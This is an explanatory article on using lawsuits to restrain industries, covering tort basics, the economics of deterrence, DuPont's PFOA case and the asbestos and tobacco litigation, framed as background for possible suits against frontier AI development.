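# Lawsuits as a way to restrain an industry: tobacco, asbestos, lead paint, opioids and frontier AI

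## How lawsuits put pressure on an industry

In the United States, people harmed by a product, and the governments that pay for the harm, have often sued industries that legislatures had left alone. Makers of asbestos, cigarettes, lead paint, opioid painkillers, guns and social media services have all faced such lawsuits, with very different results. Plaintiffs have since sued artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some ask judges to stop the development of frontier models, which are models at or near the leading edge of capability. Some advocates want a pause, a halt to the training of more capable frontier models for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. Whether courts could help them get one depends on what a civil suit can do to a company and what it usually does.

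### The parts of a civil suit

In a civil suit, a plaintiff asks a court to make a defendant pay money or change its behavior, and nobody goes to prison if the defendant loses. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* explains that the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence", while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the suits against industries allege a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another.

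Plaintiffs generally need an injury of their own, not just disapproval of an industry. For negligence, the most familiar tort, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says they must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, such as a driver's duty to take reasonable care, and breached it, perhaps by looking at a phone. They must also prove that they suffered a harm that courts recognize and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Plaintiffs in industrial cases often fail to prove causation because a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure has many possible causes.

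Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a defect existed at the time of sale and caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. Plaintiffs can bring claims against anyone in the chain of sale, including a retailer who knew nothing of the defect, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Courts adopted strict liability from the 1960s onward. In the 1980s, many states began to limit what plaintiffs could recover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014).

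A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety, and the plaintiff is usually a government. Because the injury is to the public, a city can sue over a hazard as a whole without proving each resident's illness separately. The usual remedy is abatement, in which the defendant removes the hazard or pays for its removal. Courts can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The main suits against AI development rely on a separate California statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

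Ordinary damages compensate the plaintiff. When a defendant has behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. The Constitution and many statutes limit the size of punitive damages.

A state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, can sue on behalf of the state or its people. Attorneys general often hire private firms on a contingency fee, which means the lawyers take a share of the winnings and get nothing if they lose. Crowell & Moring, a defense-side law firm, objects in *The New State Lottery* (2018) that some of these contracts have gone to firms that gave money to the attorney general's campaign. Injured individuals also depend on contingency fees, since few could pay for years of litigation, and their lawyers therefore choose cases much as investors would. Shapira and Zingales point out in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*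 (2026) that plaintiffs' firms usually finance cases from their own earnings or from debt, and so avoid long cases over chemicals that nobody has studied.

Once a judge lets a suit proceed, discovery begins, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. When many similar federal suits exist, a panel of judges can gather them before one judge for this pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 68,914 actions over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder pending before a single judge in New Jersey on August 3, 2026. Because no court could try them all, the judge holds bellwether trials, which are test trials of one or a few cases, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth.

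The parties to a lawsuit usually settle. Federal courts closed 311,520 civil cases in the year to September 2019 and held 2,228 trials, a rate of 0.7%, as the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom noted in a 2022 review for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. A settlement normally ends the claims without an admission of fault. Besides money, it may include conduct terms, which require the company to change what it does.

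Defendants can also seek protection through legislation. Under a rule known as preemption, federal law can displace conflicting state law, including state tort claims. Congress or a state legislature can also pass a liability shield that bars or limits suits against an industry.

### Five channels of pressure

Even when a company wins a lawsuit, it pays legal fees and its executives spend time on the case. If it loses or settles, it pays the plaintiffs as well. In the economists' account, the purpose of lawsuits is to make a company pay for the injuries it causes, so that it takes them into account when it decides what to sell. The company may also pass the cost on to its customers, in which case the product stays on the market at a higher price and somewhat fewer people buy it.

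The documents that a lawsuit exposes can matter more than what the company has to pay. Engstrom's review discusses an article by Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav, who argue that suits improve safety largely by bringing information out. In one of their examples, a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton found a faulty ignition switch in the 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt she had driven, which led General Motors to recall some 8.7 million vehicles. In another, litigation over hamburgers contaminated with E. coli led to new federal standards for cooking meat. But plaintiffs can also agree to secrecy in return for more money, which Burch and Lahav call a "secrecy premium". The families who sued the gun maker Remington over the Sandy Hook school shooting obtained $73 million from its insurers and the release of thousands of pages of documents, and their lawyer said they could have settled sooner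 if they had given up the documents. Judges have often made secrecy easy, according to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), by routinely sealing court filings and by treating protective orders, which forbid lawyers to share what they find, as a formality.

Court orders and settlement terms on conduct directly restrict how a company does business. A settlement can go further than a verdict because an injunction must address the wrong the plaintiff proved, while a settlement can include almost anything both sides will sign. The 1998 tobacco settlement, for example, included restrictions on the industry that the states had never raised in their lawsuits.

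Investors, lenders and insurers may react before any court rules. In principle, a large pending liability makes a company's shares less attractive, its loans more expensive and its insurance harder to buy. The evidence from pollution cases is discouraging. Research that Shapira and Zingales cite finds that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders, compared with when they cheat customers or investors. Shapira and Zingales study DuPont, a chemical company that for six decades released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. By the time the press began to take the story seriously, in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shortly before it lost its first bellwether trial, DuPont moved the business into a separate firm, Chemours, and afterwards referred journalists there.

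Litigation can also lead to new legislation. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, call this the "catalyst" theory: suits draw attention to a problem and uncover who knew what, which makes it politically easier to act against a powerful industry. They cite tobacco and opioids, where a burst of official and private action accompanied the suits. The timing is limited evidence, since the same public anger could have caused both the suits and the action. Engstrom and Rabin also acknowledge that suits sometimes have no visible effect on regulation, or replace political action ("crowding-out"). Suits over guns provoked a backlash in the legislature. Barnes, in *The Politics of Litigation*, adds two risks to crowding-out and backlash: path dependence, in which an early choice to use the courts narrows later options, and individualization, in which a social problem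 is reduced to a dispute between particular parties. Barnes finds that scholars have identified these risks without establishing how often they occur.

### A scale of restraint

A large payment is easy to mistake for a large change. It helps to rank outcomes by how far the company actually moves:

1. It pays and carries on.
2. It adds warnings.
3. It changes its marketing.
4. It changes the product, or the way it makes it.
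5. It withdraws the product.
6. It stops developing products of that kind.

DuPont stayed on the lowest step for decades. It settled with a farming family in 2001 and with a whole community in 2005, but kept making Teflon the old way until 2013, when it stopped "as lawsuits mounted", according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches. That change moved DuPont to the fourth step, since Teflon itself stayed on sale. The General Motors recall is also an example of the fourth step.

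The sixth step is the one that matters to advocates of a pause. Lawsuits seldom aim at it, but it can happen as a side effect. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi criticizes liability on the grounds that it does the most harm to new products with uncertain risks, because courts handle uncertainty badly and make unpredictable awards.

### Why the threat may not deter

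Imagine a company that earns $2 billion a year from a dangerous product. Its lawyers see a 10% chance that it will have to pay $20 billion in eight years' time. The expected payment is 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion. But money due later costs less now, because the company can invest it in the meantime. At a return of 10% a year, a dollar grows to $2.14 in eight years, so the company needs to set aside only $2 billion ÷ 2.14, about $0.9 billion. That is less than half of one year's profit. In general:

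cost today = chance of paying × amount ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years

The result changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Situation | Chance of paying | Amount | Years until payment | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $20 billion | 8 | $0.9 billion |
| Higher probability | 50% | $20 billion | 8 | $4.7 billion |
| Earlier date | 10% | $20 billion | 2 | $1.7 billion |
| Punitive damages triple the bill | 10% | $60 billion | 8 | $2.8 billion |
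| All three together | 50% | $60 billion | 2 | $24.8 billion |

The company's response depends on which step of the scale is in question. Suppose a safer design costs $0.5 billion and removes the liability. The redesign pays for itself once the chance of a judgment passes about 5%. Withdrawing the product would give up eight years of profit at $2 billion a year, worth about $10.7 billion today, whereas a $20 billion judgment in eight years costs about $9.3 billion today even if it is certain. On these numbers withdrawal is never the profitable choice, so the ordinary threat of damages favors cheap fixes.

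DuPont's records provide a real example of this calculation. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached the water supplies of communities near a plant. They could stop using the chemical, keep using it but incinerate the emissions, or carry on as before. They carried on and doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the Teflon business was worth about $1.1 billion in 1984 money and that the incinerator would have cost about $19 million. Over the following 33 years DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in fines and settlements, including $670 million in 2017 for 3,500 suits after the bellwether trials. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, those payments came to roughly $100 million. The incinerator was therefore worth buying only if the managers thought the chance of getting caught was at least 19%. Abandoning PFOA would have made no financial sense even if they had known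 exactly what DuPont would later pay. Shapira and Zingales conservatively estimate the harm to neighbors' health at $369 million.

No memo gives the managers' estimate of the chance, so it is unclear whether they thought it was below 19%. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have looked small, because DuPont's eventual exposure depended on several lucky events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case through a family connection. Executives wrote carelessly in the early days of email. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxin to sue for the cost of medical monitoring. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent a $70 million award on a health study of some 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases. Shapira and Zingales note that four independent events with even odds all happen only 6.25% of the time. But that is the probability of only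 one route to exposure, and a company might be caught by another. The effect of the delay is much harder to dispute.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties would solve the problem. A heavier penalty gives a company more reason to hide evidence, and juries tend to set punitive damages by the defendant's wealth, not by the odds of detection. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth. Once an award exceeds that amount, the company is judgment-proof, and a larger award does not deter it further.

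### Regulation through litigation

Scholars disagree about whether courts should regulate industries at all. *When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) offers a limited defense. It accepts that regulators are generally thought better at keeping products safe, but argues that when manufacturers conceal what they know, a tort suit is sometimes the only way to make them disclose it. *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation* (Luff, 2015) goes further, arguing that courts have been better than other institutions at producing technical information about tobacco and can avoid barriers that stop others from regulating. *Theorizing About Trial Courts* (Mather, 1998) focuses on effects other than verdicts. It argues that the tobacco suits changed how people defined the problem and which policies they thought possible, and gave the industry's opponents new resources.

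DuPont's history supports the claim that ordinary regulation can fail. The company helped shape the 1976 federal law on toxic substances, which presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. A West Virginia regulator who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

Critics reply that a failure of regulation does not entitle lawyers to write the rules. Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, describes suits as a "financial lever" that forces companies to accept negotiated policies with little public input. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, make the same criticism of the 1998 settlement, which in their view set a tax and a body of regulation without a legislative vote, rulemaking or public comment, and gave plaintiffs' lawyers billions of dollars in contingency fees. Polinsky and Shavell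 (2010) object that moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal costs, and they judge product liability often unwarranted where markets and regulators already do enough to make products safe.

The views of the Yale law professor Peter Schuck are harder to classify. His chapter in a 2005 University of Michigan Press book is titled "Why Regulating Guns through Litigation Won't Work", but according to McGovern's *Looking to the Future of Mass Torts*, he also thought that talk of a "crisis" in mass torts was inaccurate.

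Many of these arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Wagner's case concerns makers who hide what they know, while Polinsky and Shavell's is strongest for products that regulators already understand. The complaint about process applies in both settings. Most states elect their attorneys general, but a settlement made in private still avoids the hearings and votes that a statute requires. Wagner has since identified a different weakness. Discovery finds only what a company has learned, and Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that companies that control the research can hold off liability, because plaintiffs need that research to show causation. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA exposure, but the executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

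## Asbestos: liability that bankrupted the makers

Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral that American shipyards, factories and builders used for much of the twentieth century in insulation, cement, flooring and brakes. Workers who breathed the dust developed diseases that took decades to appear. Their lawsuits cost more than any other personal injury litigation in US history, according to the economist Michelle White, and drove most of the leading makers into bankruptcy. The country now uses almost no asbestos. The dates only partly support crediting the lawsuits for this, although asbestos looks like the strongest case on record of lawsuits ending the use of a product.

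### Borel and the duty to warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. Surgeons removed his right lung the next year, and doctors found that he also had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. He died before the trial, but he had testified under oath that he used to blow dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" and that he and the other insulators believed it dissolved in the lungs. He knew the dust was bad for him but not that it could kill him, and he said he "would have gotten out of it" if he had known.

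Workers' compensation, a form of no-fault insurance, generally prevents injured workers from suing their own employers, so Borel sued the companies that made the insulation. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for several southern states, upheld a jury verdict in his favor under strict liability. The court held that insulation sold without an adequate warning was defective, and that the makers owed that warning to the workers who handled it as well as the contractors who bought it.

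The makers could not plead ignorance. The court traced the medical evidence back to a British case in 1924 and found that by the mid-1930s doctors everywhere accepted the hazard. It held each maker to the knowledge of an expert, who would follow the research and test the product. According to Widener Law, a law school, the court refused to judge the makers by industry custom because whole industries could then escape liability by neglecting research. These rules partly address the deliberate ignorance that Wagner describes. But a plaintiff must still prove what proper tests would have found, and Borel could do so only because outside doctors had been studying asbestos for decades.

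Borel also had to show whose dust had made him ill. He had worked at many sites with many brands. Asbestos fibers stay in the lungs and keep damaging them for years, so no doctor could tell which exposure was responsible. The court held the makers jointly liable, so he could collect the whole award from any of them.

Mesothelioma made it much easier to prove what had caused a plaintiff's illness, since asbestos is its only established cause. Lawyers call such an illness a signature disease, and few products cause one as distinctive. Lung cancer is harder to tie to asbestos because defendants can blame smoking. In a later New Jersey case, the doctor of a worker named James Fischer attributed 60% of his disability to asbestos and the drugs he took for his lungs, 30% to lung disease from smoking and 10% to his heart.

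### The Sumner Simpson papers

Borel won without proving that the makers had hidden anything. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained that proof later in the 1970s, through discovery of the files of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan. The wider public learned of the industry's papers from congressional hearings in 1978, according to Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of corporations.

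The New Jersey Supreme Court quoted the letters in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986). In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Simpson whether she could now print an article about asbestosis, which he had earlier asked her not to do. He sent her letter to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, the largest maker, and wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that the subject should get minimal publicity, but said any article should use American data, which made the disease look milder than British data did. In 1941 Brown told Simpson that he expected the editor to leave out a review of a book linking asbestos to lung disease.

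These letters added little to a claim for compensation, because New Jersey's version of strict liability did not let a maker defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the danger. They mattered for punitive damages, which required proof that the defendant knew of the risk and disregarded it. Fischer, who had handled asbestos mainly between 1938 and 1942, won $86,000 in compensation, and his wife won $5,000. The jury added $300,000 in punitive damages, $240,000 of it against Johns-Manville, and the court upheld the award. Plaintiffs in other cases also used the papers to support punitive claims. In one of them, *Gold v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1982), Raybestos asked a federal judge to dismiss those claims or try them separately.

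The punishment came about fifty years after the letters. Discounted at 10% a year, a dollar of those damages was worth less than one cent in 1935, so an executive who foresaw the verdict exactly would still have had almost no financial reason to print a warning.

Punitive damages also took money that sick people needed. In 1991, as the makers' money ran short, Judge Charles Weiner, who managed the federal asbestos suits, began setting punitive claims aside while compensation claims went ahead. Behrens and Silverman (2011), in *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation*, defend the practice as a way to slow the bankruptcies.

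### Johns-Manville and the trusts

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, when it could still pay its debts. It used Chapter 11, the part of the Bankruptcy Code that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates what it owes, and the filing halted the lawsuits against it. The bankruptcy judge later wrote that the company had filed because it anticipated "massive personal injury liability in the future".

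*Asbestos Litigation* (2005), by the research organization RAND, covers what came next and is the fullest account of the money. In 1988 the court confirmed a plan that moved all present and future asbestos claims to a new trust and let the company continue without them. The trust received more than $3 billion in assets, mostly bonds and insurance money, along with 80% of the company's stock. The planners had expected 50,000 to 100,000 future claims. Within two years the trust had paid out so much that a judge stopped most payments. When they resumed in 1995, claimants received 10% of the value of their claims, and in 2001 the rate fell to 5%. By then, consultants were forecasting 1.5 million to 2.5 million more claims.

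Because the trust owned most of the stock, the people Johns-Manville had injured stood to gain if the company continued to succeed. Bankruptcy punished the previous shareholders but did not close the business.

Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 1994 as section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. If 75% of current claimants vote for the plan, a judge can issue a channeling injunction, which sends every asbestos claim against the company to its trust. People who will fall ill later have no vote, though a representative negotiates for them. The voting rule gives the most influence to the law firms with the most clients, and RAND suggests that this may have encouraged some of them to file large numbers of claims. Purdue Pharma, the opioid maker, later sought protection from its own lawsuits through bankruptcy.

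Some companies tried to shed the liability while keeping their profitable businesses. In 1986 Raymark, the successor to Sumner Simpson's company, created a subsidiary called Raytech, which ended up with Raymark's two remaining profitable divisions and none of its asbestos liability. Courts ruled that Raytech had inherited the liability anyway, but the litigation over that question lasted until 1998.

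### Who was paid, and who paid

RAND estimates that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. Defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion.

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and expenses | $19 billion | 27% |
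| Kept by claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

For every dollar that reached a claimant, about $1.33 was spent on getting it there. Claimants received an average of roughly $41,000 each, but payments varied enormously. Law firms had learned to screen workers for signs of exposure, file hundreds of cases together and settle them as a group. Some defendants reportedly paid a few hundred dollars on virtually every claim because that cost less than fighting. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants could still live normally. They had a reason to file early because in many states the time limit for suing began when a scan first showed scarring.

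In 1997 and 1999 the US Supreme Court rejected two settlements meant to resolve large groups of future claims. Filings then surged, and 36 companies facing many asbestos claims went bankrupt between 2000 and mid-2004, bringing the total since 1976 to at least 73. Each bankruptcy halted the suits against that company, so lawyers sought more money from the remaining defendants and looked for new companies to sue. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) describes these "peripheral" defendants as companies that sealed asbestos inside their products, distributed products containing it, or owned buildings where it was present. By 2002 the defendants came from 75 of the 83 industries in the federal classification.

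Such companies may owe something to people they exposed. But RAND argues that managers have no reason to change their conduct if they believe liability has little to do with it. The bankruptcy trusts further complicate the division of liability. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) found that a solvent defendant's payment reflects the share owed by bankrupt companies only if someone presents evidence that the plaintiff used the bankrupt companies' products.

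### What ended the use of asbestos

American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and fell steeply well before most of the money changed hands.

| Year | US use (metric tons) | Lawsuits | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 800,000 | Fifth Circuit upholds *Borel* | Workplace limit one year old |
| 1980 | about 360,000 | About 20,000 claimants by the early 1980s | Workplace limit tightened in 1976 |
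| 1990 | under 50,000 | Manville trust suspends most payments | 1989 ban under challenge in court |
| 2002 | under 10,000 | 730,000 claimants; $70 billion spent | Most of the 1989 ban struck down |
| 2024 | 110 | Claims continue | Chrysotile ban issued |

Asbestos use had more than halved before Johns-Manville went bankrupt. Claims rose sharply in the 1990s, when there was little use left to discourage, so most of the $70 billion went to claims over old exposures and can have had only a small effect on current sales. The prospect of liability after *Borel*, and the warnings the decision required, could have reduced sales earlier. There is some evidence that warnings threatened sales. In 1976 Kenneth Smith, a former medical director at the company, testified that it had weighed whether a caution label would "cut out sales". If the makers were right to worry, a legal duty to warn would have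 reduced demand.

Campaigning by doctors and unions, federal regulation and substitute materials also put pressure on the industry in the same years. In the 1960s Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, published studies of disease among insulation workers, with their union's cooperation. His work gave plaintiffs much of their medical evidence, so this campaign partly caused the lawsuits as well as adding to their pressure. In 1972 the Labor Department limited the fibers allowed in workplace air, under a safety law passed two years earlier. In *Casualties of the Workplace*, his reporting for *The New Yorker*, Brodeur (1973) judged the first limit far too weak, since a worker could still inhale as many as thirty million fibers a day. But employers had to meet it whether or not anyone sued, and the department tightened it repeatedly. Manufacturers also found substitutes, such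 as fiberglass, that made it affordable to stop using asbestos.

No study cited here separates these effects. Flanagan (2025), in *Asbestos*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary of the mineral, connects the closure of the last American producer in 2002 to a decline in use associated with "health and liability issues", which groups two possible causes together. Flanagan (2020), in an earlier edition, adds a third, that asbestos lost markets to substitutes and new technology. The European Union banned asbestos from 2005 without litigation on the American scale, so a country did not need mass lawsuits to stop using it. World consumption was still about 1 million tons in 2019. American suits probably hastened a decline that had several causes and made it very unattractive for a company to return to the business, but nobody can say what percentage of the decline they caused.

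The lawsuits came too late for most of the people exposed. RAND cites a projection of about 89,000 new American cases of mesothelioma between 2005 and 2049, largely from work done decades earlier. Calhoun and Hiller argue in *Coping with Insidious Injuries* that long delays and scattered victims let powerful companies such as Johns-Manville postpone liability and sometimes escape it.

### The bans

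Liability on this scale did not produce a ban. In 1989, after about a decade of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered almost all asbestos products off the market in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had decided *Borel*, struck down most of the order. The law on toxic substances required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection, and the judges found that the agency had not properly considered milder ones. They also objected to the cost, since by the EPA's own figures banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years at $43 million to $76 million each. The bans on new uses and on a few old products, such as flooring felt, survived.

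Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. The main user was the chlorine industry, which had asbestos diaphragms in plants that made about a third of the country's chlorine. The industry had kept using asbestos through fifty years of lawsuits. The diaphragms stay inside industrial equipment, where they expose far fewer people than insulation did, and replacing them means rebuilding expensive plants. The rule gave some of those plants up to twelve years to convert.

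Industry groups challenged the new rule, again in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the ban, but it dropped that plan in July. The U.S. Geological Survey reported in *Asbestos* (2026) that the last permitted use, in gaskets for handling nuclear waste, would stop by the end of 2037, but cautioned that the 2025 legal proceedings might change the deadlines.

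Even an outright court ban on asbestos may not stop the industry quickly. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, home to the country's only producer, passed a law allowing the mine to operate for five more years. That period starts only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine, and they had not done so by the end of September 2025.

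## Tobacco: secret documents, state lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

Asbestos makers lost their leading case in 1973, and the largest was bankrupt within a decade. Cigarette makers faced their first suits in 1954 but paid plaintiffs nothing for about forty years. In 1997 and 1998 they settled with the states, promising more than $200 billion, limits on their advertising and public access to their files. They kept selling cigarettes at a higher price, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlements.

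### Forty years of defeats

Individuals brought more than 800 claims against cigarette makers between the mid-1950s and 1994, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Few of the early claims reached a jury. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The second wave of tobacco litigation* cites lawyers' estimates that nearly 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s, and that only 10 or 15 of them ended with a verdict or ruling for the industry. Most of the other plaintiffs gave up.

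Douglas, Davis and Beasley, in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, describe a two-part defense in which the companies blamed smokers for continuing to smoke despite the warnings, while denying that the warnings were accurate. A smoker who had seen a warning on every pack since 1966 had a harder time winning a jury's sympathy than Clarence Borel, who had not known that asbestos dust could kill him.

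The companies also made the suits very expensive. They questioned many witnesses under oath and filed many motions, and plaintiffs' lawyers, who worked on contingency fees, had to pay for the response. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, told colleagues in a memo, paraphrasing General Patton, that the company had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all [of] his" money.

### Cipollone v. Liggett

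Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in a New Jersey federal court in August 1983, and she died the next year. Their lawyers were willing to spend far more than earlier plaintiffs' lawyers had, and obtained more of the industry's internal documents than anyone before them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the couple claimed that the companies could have designed safer cigarettes, had failed to warn smokers, had promised in advertisements that smoking was safe, and had lied about the risks and conspired to hide them.

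The companies replied that federal law preempted the suit. A 1965 statute required a health warning on each pack, and a 1969 statute barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. Neither mentioned lawsuits, so the dispute was over whether a jury's award of damages counted as a state requirement. The trial judge thought the suit could proceed, but in 1986 an appeals court blocked any claim that depended on what the companies had said in advertising and public relations after the start of 1966.

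After a four-month trial, the jury awarded Cipollone's husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising. It rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. The jury also found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers before 1966, but it put 80% of the responsibility on Rose Cipollone for smoking when she knew the danger, so her estate received nothing.

At the Supreme Court, three justices would have let all the claims proceed and two would have barred them all, so the middle position of the other four decided the case. Smokers could not argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings or had played down the official warning. They could still sue over broken promises, deliberate deception and conspiracy, because the duty not to deceive people is not specific to smoking.

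The ruling took away most of the failure-to-warn claim, which had beaten the asbestos makers. Plaintiffs now had their best chance if they could prove that the companies had lied, and the proof was in the companies' files. The appeals court had ordered a new trial on several issues in the Cipollones' case, and the original judge had been removed from it after remarking elsewhere that the industry was hiding evidence, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. The family dropped the suit in November 1992, after nine years, because their lawyers could not afford to continue.

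### Leaked papers and a new kind of plaintiff

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ABC television program reported that cigarette makers were controlling the nicotine in their products. In May, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box containing 4,000 pages of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson's documents, according to the University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts". Glantz put the documents in the university library, and the company sued to remove them. It lost, and the state's highest court refused to hear its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *UCSF Brown & Williamson Collection*. Medical researchers then published studies of the documents. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) described the company's internal work on the pharmacology of nicotine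 from 1962 to 1984, and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how lawyers helped choose the industry's scientific projects.

Evidence that nicotine is addictive threatened the industry's best defense, that smokers chose to smoke. A memo later made public from the files of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations body, passed on a warning from one of the industry's law firms: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'".

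Mississippi avoided the question of smokers' choice by suing for its own costs, since the state had never chosen to smoke. It was paying to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. *Tobacco Litigation Trials* describes how Mike Lewis, a lawyer, took the idea to his friend Michael Moore, the state's attorney general, and to the trial lawyer Richard Scruggs. Moore filed the suit in May 1994. The governor, Kirk Fordice, sided with the industry and unsuccessfully asked the Mississippi Supreme Court to stop the case. Minnesota sued the same year, and more than 40 states eventually sued.

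The state suits relied largely on consumer protection and antitrust law, which focused the cases on the companies' conduct. They also brought together well-financed private law firms, so the companies could no longer count on outspending their opponents. Campaigners had wanted lawsuits like these for years. Richard Daynard, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston, chaired the Tobacco Products Liability Project, which promoted lawsuits as a public health measure.

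Other lawyers, from a coalition of more than 50 firms, tried to combine the claims of every addicted smoker in the country into a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The Fifth Circuit refused to allow it in 1996. Flight attendants also brought a class action, over smoke in aircraft cabins. The companies settled it in 1997 by creating a $300 million research foundation and agreeing to support a ban on smoking on flights, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*.

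The industry's united front also broke in 1997, when Liggett, the company that had lost to the Cipollones, settled with a group of states. A news report in the files of the Alaska Legislature says its head, Bennett LeBow, promised to avoid marketing that appealed to children and to print "Smoking is Addictive" on every pack. The deal cost Liggett little, and LeBow later testified in Minnesota that the company might end up paying nothing, the Minnesota Daily reported. But Liggett had now publicly conceded that smoking is addictive, which the other companies were still denying in court.

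### The Minnesota documents

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued the tobacco companies together with the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota. He told his outside lawyers, Michael Ciresi and Roberta Walburn, to concentrate first on documents. Many other lawyers thought the leaked papers were enough. In *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, Walburn (1999) explains that her team disagreed because the companies had produced almost no internal papers in the suits of the 1950s through the 1970s, and only about 1.7 million pages in the 1980s. Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages.

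The companies resisted for most of four years. Their lawyers said they did not understand phrases such as "smoking and health" in the state's requests. The state needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the companies' indexes of their own files. The papers the companies eventually produced included thousands of pages about beetles that eat tobacco. The companies also claimed that many scientific papers were confidential legal advice. Near the end of the trial, the courts forced them to give up about 40,000 of these documents, some because they were science and others because legal privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud.

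According to a report on a visit by three British scientists to American tobacco companies in 1958, all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. A 1969 Philip Morris paper asked whether the company really wanted to promote cigarette smoke as a drug, and added, "It is, of course". The documents let the lawyers contradict witnesses who still denied all this. In 1998 Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that everybody in the world believed smoking caused disease, but that he did not know whether it had killed anyone.

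Walburn thinks the earlier suits would have gone differently if plaintiffs had had these papers in the 1950s. Many probably would have, but it is hard to say how much difference the documents made on their own, because the leaked papers and the state's new legal theory appeared at the same time.

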